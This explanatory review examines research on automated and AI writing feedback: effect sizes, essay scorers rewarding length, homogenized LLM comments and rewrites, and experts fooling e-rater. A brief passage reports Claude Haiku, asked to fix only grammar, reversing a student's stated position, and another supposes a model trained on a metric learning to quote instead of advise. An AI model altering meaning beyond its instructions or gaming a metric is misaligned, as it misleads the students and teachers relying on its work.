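The meta-analysis found significant benefits from two established tools, Grammarly and the Chinese service Pigai, but not from ChatGPT. The differences between types of tool were not significant, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT's feedback was worse. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and the review covered studies published up to the end of 2024, so researchers had little time to run experiments with it and could not have tested current models.

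Fleckenstein and colleagues had earlier combined 20 studies with 2,828 students and found an average effect of 0.55. Their results for persistence point the other way:

| Outcome | Average effect | Significantly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of the same text | 0.27 | No |
| New writing task | 0.65 | Yes |
| Test straight after the feedback period | 0.57 | Yes |
| Later test | 0.27 | No |

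The larger effect on new tasks surprised the researchers, since revising a draft with comments on it should be easier than writing a new essay. The difference between 0.27 for revisions and 0.65 for new tasks was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. It may also reflect how long the experiments lasted. Feedback over one or two sessions had an average effect of 0.18, compared with 0.66 over longer periods. A one-lesson experiment has time for little more than a revision, while a semester-long experiment can easily end with a new essay. The difference between revisions and new tasks may therefore partly be a difference in length of practice. There were too few studies to separate the effect of the task from the effect of duration.

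Fleckenstein and colleagues also found an average effect of 0.57 for content and 0.61 for language, so their results give little support to the idea that automated feedback improves only the surface of students' writing.

The effects differ widely between studies. Fleckenstein and colleagues calculated a *prediction interval*, the estimated range of true effects to expect in similar studies, of −1.02 to 2.12. A school that adopts a tool because the average effect is 0.55 could therefore see a huge improvement, no improvement or a serious decline. Of the 84 effects in the analysis, 25 were zero or negative.

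### Why other reviews report larger effects

*The effectiveness of automated writing evaluation in EFL/ESL writing* (Ngo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of people learning English. In 24 studies, students with automated feedback outperformed other students, with an average effect size of 0.59. In 34 studies, they improved on their own earlier work, with an average effect size of 0.98.

The second figure, 0.98, has the same problem as the 1.2 in the example. Students who use a feedback tool for a semester also attend lessons, read English, write more essays and become familiar with the test. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the tool and everything else, so 0.98 is a poor estimate of what the feedback contributed.

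The 0.59 is better, but it relies on tests taken after the feedback period, so it ignores where each group started. To check how much this matters, Fleckenstein and colleagues left the earlier tests out of their own data, and the average effect rose from 0.55 to 0.77. The difference was not significant, but one would expect such a rise if the groups with feedback often started slightly ahead.

Zhai and Ma reported an even larger average of 0.86 from 26 studies. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that Zhai and Ma also ignored the earlier tests, and that their method did not account for several results coming from the same study.

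| Review | Studies | Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer and colleagues | 33 | Comparison groups | 0.36 |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | 20 | Other groups, with starting levels where available | 0.55 |
| Ngo and colleagues | 24 | Other groups, final tests only | 0.59 |
| Zhai and Ma | 26 | Other groups, final tests only | 0.86 |
| Ngo and colleagues | 34 | The same students earlier | 0.98 |

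The reviews cover different students and tools, so starting levels cannot explain all the variation. Also, if researchers tend to publish only when a tool works, every average in the table is too high. Fleckenstein and colleagues looked for the lopsided pattern of results that such selection usually produces and did not find it. But they included only journal articles, and a test on 20 studies can easily miss a moderate bias.

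### Is automated feedback as good as human feedback?

A tool's measured effect depends heavily on what the comparison group received, because a tool that is much better than no feedback might still be much worse than a good teacher. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' analysis, the average effect was 0.59 against groups that received no feedback. It was 0.40, and not significantly different from zero, against groups that received other feedback, such as comments from a teacher, classmates or a simpler automated tool.

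In *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) combined 41 studies that compared AI feedback directly with human feedback, with 4,813 students in writing and other subjects. The average difference in performance was 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60). They describe AI feedback as "potentially as effective as human feedback".

The word "potentially" is important because the result doesn't show that the two kinds of feedback are equal. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But by the usual convention, a positive number favours the AI group, so the interval ranges from AI feedback being slightly worse to its being much better. A difference of 0.60 would be larger than the average benefit of automated feedback in Scherer and colleagues' review.

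To show equality, researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, such as 0.10, and then check that the whole confidence interval falls between −0.10 and 0.10. Kaliisa and colleagues' interval extends about 0.36 on either side of its centre. Its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of studies, so narrowing it enough would take about 500 similar studies instead of 41, even if the true difference were zero.

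The studies also differ from one another in ways that more studies would not fix. Kaliisa and colleagues estimated that 95% of the variation in results among language and writing studies came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The studies used different AI systems, and the "human" feedback came sometimes from teachers and sometimes from other students, whose comments are much easier to match than an experienced teacher's.

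Human feedback does not always help either. Kaliisa and colleagues cite a 1996 review by Kluger and DeNisi, which found that more than a third of feedback interventions made performance worse.

### Who marks the revision?

In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024) tested a language model's feedback in German classrooms. In a 90-minute lesson, 459 upper secondary students wrote an argumentative essay in English and then revised it. One group received comments from GPT-3.5, and the other revised without comments. Since both groups revised, the extra chance to work on the essay cannot explain the difference between them.

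The students with comments improved more, by an effect size of 0.19, or about two points on the imaginary 100-point test above. They also reported more motivation (0.36) and more positive emotions (0.34), so the feedback had a larger effect on how students felt than on their writing.

An automated scorer marked the revisions, which allowed a consistent comparison of hundreds of essays. But the scorer may have given higher marks for some of the same features that the language model's comments encouraged. In OpRaise, the marks from three AI models agreed more with each other than with those from human markers. The 0.19 could therefore overestimate the improvement a teacher would see. It could also be an underestimate if the students improved their arguments in ways the scorer did not detect.

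The problem is worse when the tool that gives the feedback also supplies the final score. Ferman and colleagues criticise two earlier American experiments for using one tool for both. Students who have used a system for months may have learned what raises its scores, and the comparison group has not had that chance. A higher score could then mean better writing, better knowledge of the scorer or both.

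Human judges can produce a very different result. In *The Effects of Automated Writing Evaluation Technology on Improving Student Writing*, Ernst had four college writing instructors compare 85 pairs of essays. One essay in each pair had gone through an automated feedback program. The instructors preferred that essay significantly less often than chance would predict. This was a small quasi-experiment with one program, so it does not outweigh the meta-analyses, but it shows why a tool's own scores are not enough.

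Another German trial gave 391 students in grades 10 and 11 comments on their English essay drafts from either teachers or GPT-4. Some students got GPT-4's comments immediately, and others waited as long as they would have for a teacher's. Walker, Fesler and colleagues summarise the trial in Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review of experiments with AI in education.

The groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their revisions or of their later writing. Students found immediate AI comments more useful and motivating, but did not spend longer revising or change more of the text. Since every group received comments from teachers or GPT-4, the similar results could mean that both kinds of feedback worked or that neither did much. Measuring both revisions and later writing was useful because feedback can improve one without clearly improving the other.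 In an American economics course, AI-assisted comments led to better revisions but not to significantly better results on a later test.

### From one draft to the next essay

The Brazilian trial that Ferman and colleagues ran is stronger evidence about transfer. It covered 178 public schools and about 19,000 students in their final year, who were preparing for the essay in Brazil's national university entrance exam. The researchers assigned whole schools at random to three groups:

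- In 55 schools, students wrote practice essays on a platform that instantly gave them a predicted score and selected comments from a database.
- In another 55 schools, students used the same platform, but human graders supplied the final score and comments about three days later.
- In the remaining 68 schools, students did not use the platform.

Official graders marked the exam, so students couldn't raise their results simply by learning to score well with the software. J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil* combines the exam scores with scores from a separate essay of the same kind, and reports an improvement of about 0.09 standard deviations for both versions of the platform. Adding human graders made no noticeable difference to the combined score, although students found those graders' comments more useful.

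An effect of 0.09 is small, meaning that the average student with the platform would score higher than about 54% of students without it. The effect is a quarter of Scherer and colleagues' average and a sixth of Fleckenstein and colleagues'. One reason it is smaller may be that students in the comparison schools already wrote an average of 4.9 practice essays and received comments on 3.4 of them. The trial therefore measured what the software added to ordinary teaching, which is usually what a school needs to know. Another reason may be that small studies give more erratic results, and journals are more likely to publish the impressive ones. The studies in Fleckenstein and colleagues' review had about 140 students each.

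Small effects can still be worthwhile when the software is cheap. The improvement equaled about 9% of the gap in essay scores between public and private schools. The state government later adopted the version without human graders.

The improvement was uneven. Scores for grammar and the logical structure of the essay rose by 0.06 to 0.07 standard deviations. Scores for analysis rose by 0.06 with the fully automated version and did not change with the other version. Scores rose most, by 0.14 to 0.16, for the policy proposal, a compulsory part of the essay in which students suggest a solution to a social problem. Some students may have become better at thinking about policy, while others may only have learned that a proposal is required and what graders expect it to contain.

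It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the comments themselves. Students who used the platform wrote about 1.5 more practice essays than the comparison group and discussed about 35% more essays individually with their teachers. With the fully automated version, teachers seem to have done some of the work that human graders did in the other schools. Because teachers used the software as part of a course, the result does not show what would happen if a student used it alone.

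Ferman and colleagues found no significant effect on narrative writing, though better spelling or organisation might have helped there too. They could rule out even a small amount of harm, which should reassure anyone worried that exam practice damages other writing. But they concluded that the benefits were limited to the exam essay that the platform was meant to improve.

This makes "transfer" a matter of degree. The students wrote better essays on a new topic without the software, so they had learned something about writing one kind of essay, which they had practised repeatedly under the same marking criteria.

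Other kinds of AI help can improve an essay without improving the student's later writing. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it, using either generative AI or traditional resources. Students who mainly had the AI draft their essays produced better ones while they had access to it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. This part of the analysis was exploratory because students had chosen how to use the AI, and weaker or busier students may have preferred to have it draft. The result is still consistent with an earlier edition of the review, in which Stanford SCALE reported that gains with AI often weaken or disappear when students have to work alone.

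A tool that only comments may teach more than a tool that writes the essay, because it leaves the rewriting to the student. But the boundary between the two is not very clear. If a comment includes a corrected sentence and the student pastes it into the draft, the student has done little more than someone who asked a chatbot to write the sentence.

### Does the improvement last?

The largest study, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Large-Scale Automated Writing Evaluation Implementation* (Huang and Wilson, 2025), analysed statewide data from Utah on 337,473 students in grades 4 to 11. Utah made a feedback system called Utah Compose available to its schools in 2015. The study measured success by students' results on the state English test rather than by the system's own scores.

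Students were not randomly assigned to use Utah Compose, and those who used it often might have done better anyway, so Huang and Wilson used propensity score weighting. They estimated from recorded characteristics how likely each student was to use the system often, and gave more weight to infrequent users who resembled frequent ones. For example, if frequent users were more likely to come from low-income families, infrequent users from such families would count for more in the comparison.

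*Exploring the effects of the statewide implementation of an automated writing evaluation system*, a University of Delaware dissertation on the Utah system, reports that frequent users did better on the state test than students who didn't use the system (effect size 0.17) and those who used it less often (0.11). English learners, low-income students and students in special education benefited more than other students, but not enough to catch up with them.

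Weighting can balance only recorded characteristics. Frequent users may still have had more enthusiastic teachers or worked harder in ways the data did not capture. The dissertation found that student, teacher and school factors all influenced how much students used the system. For instance, if the frequent users' teachers would have raised scores by 0.10 without the software, the effect would shrink from 0.17 to 0.07. A huge sample makes the estimate more precise but does not make the groups more alike.

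Most students also used only the system's main feature, which let them practise writing in response to set questions. Some of the improvement may have come from writing more often, and a teacher who assigned the same number of essays on paper might have achieved part of it. This may not matter to a school that wants better results, but it matters a lot for judging whether the machine's comments were any good.

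The dissertation also followed students over four school years. Those who kept using the system continued to benefit, but by less each year, and the total benefit peaked after three years. ASCD's *How Effective Is AI in Giving Writing Feedback* reports a similar decline, with gains of 9.14, 4.38 and 1.37 points in successive years on a 900-point state test. Researchers suggested students may have used the software less as they moved to high school. In their first year, students may also learn most of what a fairly simple tool can teach them.

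These figures describe students who continued to use the software, so they do not show whether any improvement would last without it. To find out, researchers would have to take the tool away and test the students months later.

Few experiments with newer AI tools do this. In a repository of 1,686 papers on AI in education, Walker and colleagues found only 52 studies that could credibly test cause and effect. Many of the others were surveys, descriptions or reviews that didn't try to. But of 868 recently added papers, 201 reported experiments or quasi-experiments, and the reviewers accepted only 32. A language model did some of the initial screening and may have rejected a few good studies.

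Most of the recent studies took place outside schools, and more of them measured results in science and computing than in reading and writing. When Walker and colleagues looked for lasting benefits, the studies that found any had retested students three days to a week later. Students could remember a tutor's explanation for that long without becoming better writers.

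## Does writing converge on what the scorer rewards?

Researchers usually measure a scorer's accuracy on essays whose writers weren't tailoring them to it. The scorer may be much less accurate when a student tailors a draft to it by resubmitting until the score goes up.

Suppose a scorer combines one real quality with one proxy:

score = 0.5 × argument + 0.5 × length

An hour's work can raise a student's argument by 1 point or the length by 3, because padding an essay is easier than improving its argument. Spending the hour on length adds 1.5 to the score without improving the argument, while spending it on the argument adds only 0.5. A student with one free hour who wants a higher score therefore gains more by padding.

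Four imaginary students show what this does to the scorer's accuracy:

| Student | Argument | Length before | Score before | Hours spent on length | Length after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 8.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 7.5 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

At first, students with better arguments also write more, and the score matches the quality of the argument exactly. Then the students find out that the scorer counts length, and the weaker ones, who have the most to gain, write longer essays. The average score rises from 5 to 8, although nobody's argument has improved. The correlation between score and argument quality falls from 1 to about −0.3.

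This is an example of Goodhart's law, because length stopped being a good measure when it became a target. The original correlation was real, but it depended on students having no reason to pad their essays.

The damage would be harder to notice if everyone padded equally. If all four students spent two hours on length, every score would rise by 3 and the ranking would still be perfect. A school that checked only the correlation between machine and teacher marks would find nothing wrong. It would have to compare the averages to see the inflation.

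Developers could choose weights that make padding pointless. Argument would need more than three times the weight of length, because an hour of work raises length three times as much as it raises argument. But developers normally choose weights to predict human marks, without considering how much time a student needs to raise each feature. Any split of the weights would have predicted quality perfectly on the original four essays, so developers would have had no reason, based on those essays, to prefer weights that discourage padding.

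Real scorers depend on length too. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, compared e-rater's scores with human ratings of 192 essays by 48 students in China. E-rater's scores correlated with word count at 0.83 to 0.89. Human ratings of argument quality also correlated with length, at 0.57 to 0.59, so length was a reasonable sign of a developed argument. But when the researchers controlled for length, e-rater's scores had no significant correlation with argument quality. With only 48 essays in each comparison, the study could have missed a modest correlation.

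People who worry that automated feedback makes everyone write alike may mean one of three things. AI tools may give everyone the same comments, they may rewrite everyone's essays in the same way, or students may gradually change their writing toward whatever the scorer rewards, even when they write without the tool. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a student can ignore a comment that everyone gets, and a chatbot's rewrite of an essay shows little about how the student writes.

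### The same comments for everyone

There is good evidence that AI comments are uniform. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, collected 3,021 comments that 61 experienced English teachers in the US had written on 448 school essays. They asked six models, from GPT-5.2 to small open ones, to comment on essays from the same collection. After removing inaccurate and irrelevant comments from both sets, they measured how similar the remaining comments were.

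One measure, Self-BLEU, rises when comments share short sequences of words. The other, embedding similarity, compares meaning. A language model turns each comment into a list of numbers, and comments with similar meanings get similar lists.

Comments can differ just because the essays differ. "Change 'benifet' to 'benefit'" and "Change 'resson' to 'reason'" have few words in common, but both are spelling corrections. The researchers therefore repeated the measurements after replacing quotations and suggested wording with placeholders, which would make those two comments identical.

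| | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences (Self-BLEU) | 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.54 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.25 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Similarity of meaning, with placeholders | 0.26 | 0.38 to 0.41 |
| Comments that ask for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Comments that ask for more detail | 18% | 28% |
| Comments that give a direct correction | 25% | 56% |

The categories overlap, so the percentages don't add up to 100. The placeholders widened the gap in meaning, which suggests that more of the models' apparent variety came from the essays they were quoting.

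On the letter about computers, a mechanical comment would correct "resson", and a request for detail would ask for more about websites. A more demanding comment would ask what television and music have to do with the claim that computers benefit people. Models rarely wrote comments of this kind, which ask students to connect ideas, interpret them or evaluate their own writing. Teachers didn't write many either, but the models wrote even fewer.

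The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the human comments come from 61 people, and any one teacher may repeat a few favourite comments as often as a model does. A student with the same teacher all year might not notice much difference. The difference would be larger across a school system, where thousands of students who used to have different teachers might all get comments from one model.

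Tan and colleagues also tried to make the models' comments more varied. They asked for 20 possible comments at a time, and told the models either to estimate how likely each one was or to represent different teaching values. For the two strongest models, across essay comments and a parallel set of mathematics problems, this reduced overlap in wording (measured by Self-BLEU) by about 34% and similarity of meaning by 28%. But the type of advice changed little. Mechanical fixes became only 9% less common, and comments that asked students to interpret their ideas stayed below 5%.

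Further training did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained two small models on teachers' comments, and one model's comments were then almost exactly as varied in meaning as the teachers' (0.249 against 0.246). But only about 75% of its comments were accurate and relevant enough to keep. Both models picked up stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as teachers did. A second method, which trained the models to prefer a teacher's comment over a model's, left the mix of comment types largely unchanged. Larger models might learn more from the same data.

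Similarity scores are also proxies, used to measure variety in what students are asked to do. A developer who selected a model by its similarity score could repeat the mistake in the length example and get feedback that asks students to do the same things in different words.

### The same essays after AI rewriting

No students revised their essays in that experiment, so it can't show whether uniform comments lead to uniform writing. In most experiments on AI-assisted essays, the AI does the rewriting, which is a more drastic intervention than commenting.

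Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, started with 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American Electoral College. GPT-5-mini rewrote each essay three times under different instructions. It also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch, for a total of 6,875. The instructions for rewriting were:

- *minimal*: improve the essay and keep its topic and general direction
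- *delegative*: rewrite the essay in your own way
- *structural*: strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and connect the paragraphs better, while keeping the student's perspective

GPT-5 rated every essay three times for overall quality, from 1 to 6, and for five structural traits, from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the variance of the ratings before and after rewriting. For example, the standard deviation for cohesion, meaning how well the parts of an essay connect, fell from 0.47 to 0.22 under the minimal instructions. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by 78%.

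| | Minimal | Delegative | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality (2.69 before rewriting) | 4.55 | 4.74 | 4.23 |
| Variance in cohesion | −78% | −69% | −68% |
| Variance in originality of structure | −36% | −52% | −29% |
| Variance in depth of argument | −47% | −52% | +89% |
| Variance in range of viewpoints | +30% | +46% | +4% |
| Variance in movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +31% | +41% |

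Quality rose under all three instructions, but the essays became much more alike in how they were put together. Before rewriting, the least cohesive third of the essays averaged 2.09 for cohesion and the most cohesive third averaged 3.49. After minimal rewriting, the same two groups averaged 4.07 and 4.12. A teacher who saw only the rewritten essays could hardly have told which students needed help connecting paragraphs.

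The structural instructions reversed the effect for depth of argument. They deepened some arguments much more than others, whereas vague instructions gave most essays a similar, modest improvement. But the reversal applied to only this trait, and cohesion still lost 68% of its variance. The extra variety also may not have come from the students, since GPT-5-mini supplied the counterarguments.

The structural instructions also raised quality the least. A student who tried all three and kept the highest-scoring version would usually have chosen the delegative one, which made arguments more alike.

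Some of the uniformity may come from the scorer. Language models often avoid very high and very low marks, and GPT-5 may give about a 4 to any essay with smooth transitions. The rise in quality is also uncertain because GPT-5 was marking the work of a closely related model. No students took part, so nobody could reject a change.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) makes a better comparison. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models and asked them to revise the essays.

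The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays only a little, and in different directions. The models' revisions changed it much more, and all in the same direction, toward a kind of text that none of the students had written. The students and the models worked from the same comments, so the uniformity came from having a model do the revising. A feedback tool that comments and leaves the rewriting to the student may therefore avoid much of the effect.

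Asking the models for smaller edits did not prevent large changes. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

There is also good evidence that AI doesn't always make essays more alike. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared the essays from their experiment on American undergraduates, described in the previous section. Students allowed to use AI wrote essays that graders rated 0.34 standard deviations higher, and a detector flagged 22 percentage points more of their text as AI-generated. But their essays were no more similar to one another than the other group's. The other group's average similarity was 0.788, where 1 is the maximum, and the AI group's differed by only 0.003.

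This may be partly because most students did not have AI write for them. Of those who used AI, 61% used it only for help such as explanations, and 9% used it only to do the work for them. The similarity measure may also have been too crude. Students on the same topic had the same introductory reading, so their essays were bound to be alike in content, and a general comparison of texts could miss a change in how the paragraphs connect. Still, this was the only one of the three experiments in which students with AI chose how to use it, and it found no convergence.

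### When models play every part

FeedEval takes the student out of the process entirely. It is a system for choosing good comments on essays, which Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, tested as follows:

1. GPT-5.1 wrote eight alternative comments on each trait of an essay.
2. Three small models rated how specific, helpful and valid each comment was, and the researchers kept the best and the worst.
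3. Two very small language models, standing in for students, revised the essay with either the best or the worst comments.
4. Another model, trained on essays with human marks, scored the revisions.

The comments FeedEval chose as best led to larger improvements in the score than those it chose as worst. When GPT-5.1 itself chose the best and worst comments, the improvements did not differ consistently, so FeedEval seems to be better at choosing.

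Scores alone would be weak evidence, because a model's scores can rise while human ratings fall, as Pan and colleagues found with college application essays. But Chu and colleagues also showed 300 pairs of revised essays to three education experts, who preferred the version revised using the better comments in 70.3% of cases. The improvement was therefore probably not just a quirk of the scorer, though the same experts had rated the comments, which could have influenced their choices if they recognised the comments' effects in the revisions.

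The experiment shows that FeedEval can separate comments that help a small model revise from comments that don't. It doesn't show that the chosen comments are better than a typical comment or a teacher's, since it compared only the best with the worst. It also provides little evidence about learning. Students, unlike the model, may skip tedious comments, and the experiment didn't test whether feedback improves later essays. Chu and colleagues say the system still needs to be tested with real students.

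They also did not measure whether the revised essays became more alike. FeedEval could plausibly make them more alike, because it selects everyone's comments using one set of preferences. It learned to recognise specific comments from training data that rewarded both the proportion of a comment's sentences that refer to the essay and the proportion of the essay's sentences that the comment refers to. A comment that quoted every sentence in the essay would get a perfect score on both. This is probably harmless when FeedEval only chooses among eight ordinary comments, but a model trained to maximise these proportions might learn to quote instead of advise.

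### Do students drift toward the scorer over time?

There is very little direct evidence on this question. A convincing study would follow students who receive automated scores for months, collect new essays that they write without help, and compare the machine and human marks on those essays with the marks of similar students who never used the scorer. None of the studies here does all of this.

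*The Brand War* (2026) describes a game in which students learning English revised their writing with AI feedback, and GPT-4.1 scored each attempt. The average score rose from about 66 on the first attempt to about 80 on the fourth and fifth, but only three of the 19 students made a fifth attempt. The average gain from a student's first attempt to their last was just 3.7 points. If that figure counts the eight students who tried only once as zero gain, the other 11 gained an average of about 6 points. Much of the rise therefore came from better-scoring students staying in the game. Without human marks for these drafts, we can't tell whether the students' writing improved or only their scores.

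Barkaoui and Woodworth's data cover a longer period. The 48 students wrote the same types of essay before and after nine months of English lessons. Over that time, e-rater's scores tended to become more closely related to human ratings, whereas drift toward the scorer should weaken that relationship. However, the students had ordinary English lessons and were not trying to raise their e-rater scores, so the result is not a test of drift. It does show that the relationship can change as students become more proficient, which a study of drift would have to take into account.

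Barkaoui and Woodworth also searched for earlier work and found 30 studies from 2000 to 2020 that compared automated scores with human ratings of second-language writing. They could not identify any that examined whether the relationship between the two changes from one test occasion to the next.

Testing companies are in a better position to find out. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) tracked the gap between scores from human raters and from e-rater, a scoring program, on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. The aim was to check whether the raters were becoming stricter or more lenient, which is easier to see against a program that never changes. But a growing gap could also mean that test-takers had learned to write for the program. To tell these apart, ETS, which runs the GRE, could mix old and new essays and have the same raters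 mark them all without knowing the dates. If raters had become stricter, they would give the old essays lower scores than those essays first received.

A clear trend in student writing can have a simpler cause than AI feedback. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) analysed the homework of 283 first-year students in Estonia, who wrote 13 short essays over a semester and got AI comments on each. The share of essays that a detector classified as likely AI-written rose from 8.5% to 40.3%. Many of the students had probably stopped writing the essays themselves, so a difference between the first and last essays would not show that AI comments had changed how they wrote.

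The detector's makers don't list Estonian as a supported language. In a check, the detector correctly classified 25 human texts and 25 AI texts, but it flagged only one of 25 human texts that AI had lightly edited. The true amount of AI help could therefore be higher than detected. Researchers who want to study drift need essays written under supervision.

The best hint that writing drifts toward what the scorer rewards comes from the Brazilian trial, where students improved most on the policy proposal. But the exam required a proposal, so it is hard to call this a distortion.

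### Convergence or learning?

A teacher might reasonably welcome some convergence. Good essays tend to state a position, support it and connect one paragraph to the next. If weak writers learn to do these things, the class will write more alike, and the scorer's marks will go up because the essays are better. Even length can be a sign of learning, since a student with more to say usually writes more.

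Rising scores cannot settle the matter. With the formula at the start of this section, two students can go from a score of 4 to a score of 7 in very different ways:

| | Argument | Length | Machine score | Teacher's mark for argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both students in September | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| In June, after learning to argue | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| In June, after learning to pad | 4 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

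An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning some classes to use a scorer for a year and others to write the same number of essays without one. All the students would then write on a new topic, under supervision and without the scorer. Teachers who didn't know which class each essay came from would mark it for qualities the scorer measures badly, such as whether the reasons support the conclusion.

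A study should compare teachers' marks for essays with the same machine score, from classes that used the scorer and classes that didn't. If the marks are equal, the score still means the same thing, and any improvement is probably real. If teachers give lower marks to the essays from classes that used the scorer, those students' scores have risen more than their writing has improved. Students can improve their writing and also learn to raise the score in other ways, and the size of the gap in marks would show how much of the gain was real.

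The same essays could show whether useful variety had disappeared. Essays in a class become more alike when the worst writers improve, so researchers should compare essays that teachers consider equally good. If excellent essays from the classes with the scorer resemble one another more than those from the other classes, fewer bad essays can't fully explain the loss of variety.

Crossley and Kim (2022) collected persuasive essays from college-level writers over 16 weeks, had experts rate them, and asked whether students' use of the language features that predict those ratings changed over time. Adding an automated scorer for a random half of the classes would turn this design into a test of whether writing drifts toward what the scorer rewards.

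Inoshita and colleagues' results suggest that AI rewriting lifts weak essays but also makes the most original ones less original. The 34 student essays with the most original structures fell from an average originality score of 2.86 to 2.05, while the 505 least original ones rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Regression to the mean probably explains some of this. But if the fall is even partly real, the rewriting removed something the best students had done well, which ordinary learning shouldn't do.

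### Scorers built for people writing alone

A scorer can fail in the same way even if nobody is trying to raise a score. Developers trained systems such as e-rater on essays that people had written without help. In those essays, good grammar and clear organisation were useful signs of good reasoning, because the same students were often good at both. Hao, a research director at ETS, argued in June 2026 that AI has weakened this connection. A student can now get polished sentences from a writing tool with almost no effort, whatever the quality of the ideas.

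Under the length formula, a writer once needed an hour of work to gain 3 points from length. A chatbot can now produce the same length in seconds. It can do the same for other proxies such as grammar, vocabulary and a neat five-part structure, which together make up most of what e-rater measures.

*AI-generated Essays* (2024), an ETS study, compared e-rater's scores with human raters' scores for essays that language models wrote for the GRE. E-rater tended to score them higher than the human raters did. The human raters noticed "almost impeccable language usage but with shallow meanings", while e-rater's features rewarded the language and largely failed to detect the shallowness. The essays were written entirely by AI, so the gap is probably smaller for students who only use AI to correct a draft.

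A validation study on older essays would not have revealed this problem, because e-rater could agree with human raters on unaided writing as closely as before and still overrate a polished essay that a student got from a chatbot.

Hao recommends that future scorers give more weight to evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis, and that they screen out AI-written essays where the rules forbid them. Screening may work for essays that come straight from a chatbot, but the Estonian check suggests that light AI editing is much harder to detect. Supervised exams can prevent AI use, so the problem mostly affects unsupervised writing such as homework.

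Changing the weights is difficult. E-rater's features don't measure reasoning directly, so there is little to give more weight to. Developers could retrain the scorer on a mixture of aided and unaided essays, which would probably reduce the weight on grammar. But without data on who had help, the scorer would have to use one set of weights for both groups, and it would undervalue grammar in essays that students wrote alone, where grammar is still informative.

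## How easily can essay scorers be fooled, and did the repairs work?

Once students know that a scorer gives longer essays higher scores, they can raise their own scores by padding. Before ETS used e-rater to grade essays on the GRE, its graduate admissions test, it invited people to try to fool the scorer.

For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues recruited 27 writers, including linguistics professors, students and ETS's own writing specialists. They told the writers how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. For each GRE question they received, the writers tried to produce one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. They submitted 63 essays, and two trained readers marked each one without knowing whether its writer had wanted the score to be too high or too low.

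The same team had compared e-rater with human readers on ordinary GRE essays a year earlier, in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*. The table gives the share of essays on which two scores were within one point of each other, on a six-point scale:

| | Two human readers | E-rater and a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary essays | 99% | 93% |
| Essays written to fool e-rater | 92% | about 65% |

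The trick essays slightly reduced the human scorers' agreement with each other and greatly reduced e-rater's agreement with them. E-rater's results on ordinary essays were therefore a poor guide to how it would score essays written to fool it.

Writers found it much easier to fool e-rater into scoring an essay too high (26 of 30 attempts) than too low (10 of 24). E-rater scored eight of the overrated essays at least two points above the human average. An essay has to be good to be underrated, and good writers probably find it hard to leave out every feature that e-rater rewards. A research review by NCTE (2013), the American association of English teachers, notes that the underrated essays had subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

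The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another trick that worked was to repeat one paragraph but reword its first sentence, change a few key words and reorder the other sentences. Other writers rambled or argued illogically, but used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

Some of the 26 successes needed no trick. At the time, e-rater gave very high and very low scores less often than humans did, so it would have overrated many bad essays anyway. This could explain the six essays it overrated by only half a point, but is unlikely to explain the three it overrated by three points or more.

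Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail as the only scorer in a high-stakes test. ETS then added filters. Some flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them to human readers, as Powers and colleagues reported in 2014. Others detect essays that share very little vocabulary with the question.

### Top marks for nonsense

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, had been fooling essay scorers for years. Defenders of the scorers replied that students could not do what an expert could. Perelman explains in *BABEL Generator* that he therefore tried using another computer, which he considered less intelligent than any student.

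In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. It turns up to three keywords into a meaningless essay of long, rare words in more or less grammatical sentences. One essay about holidays contains the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

The team wanted to show that the marks did not depend on meaning, which would follow if scorers gave high marks to meaningless text. They also wanted to show that teachers could train students to supply the right proxies if a simple program could supply them. The second point is a prediction about students, so BABEL by itself could prove only the first.

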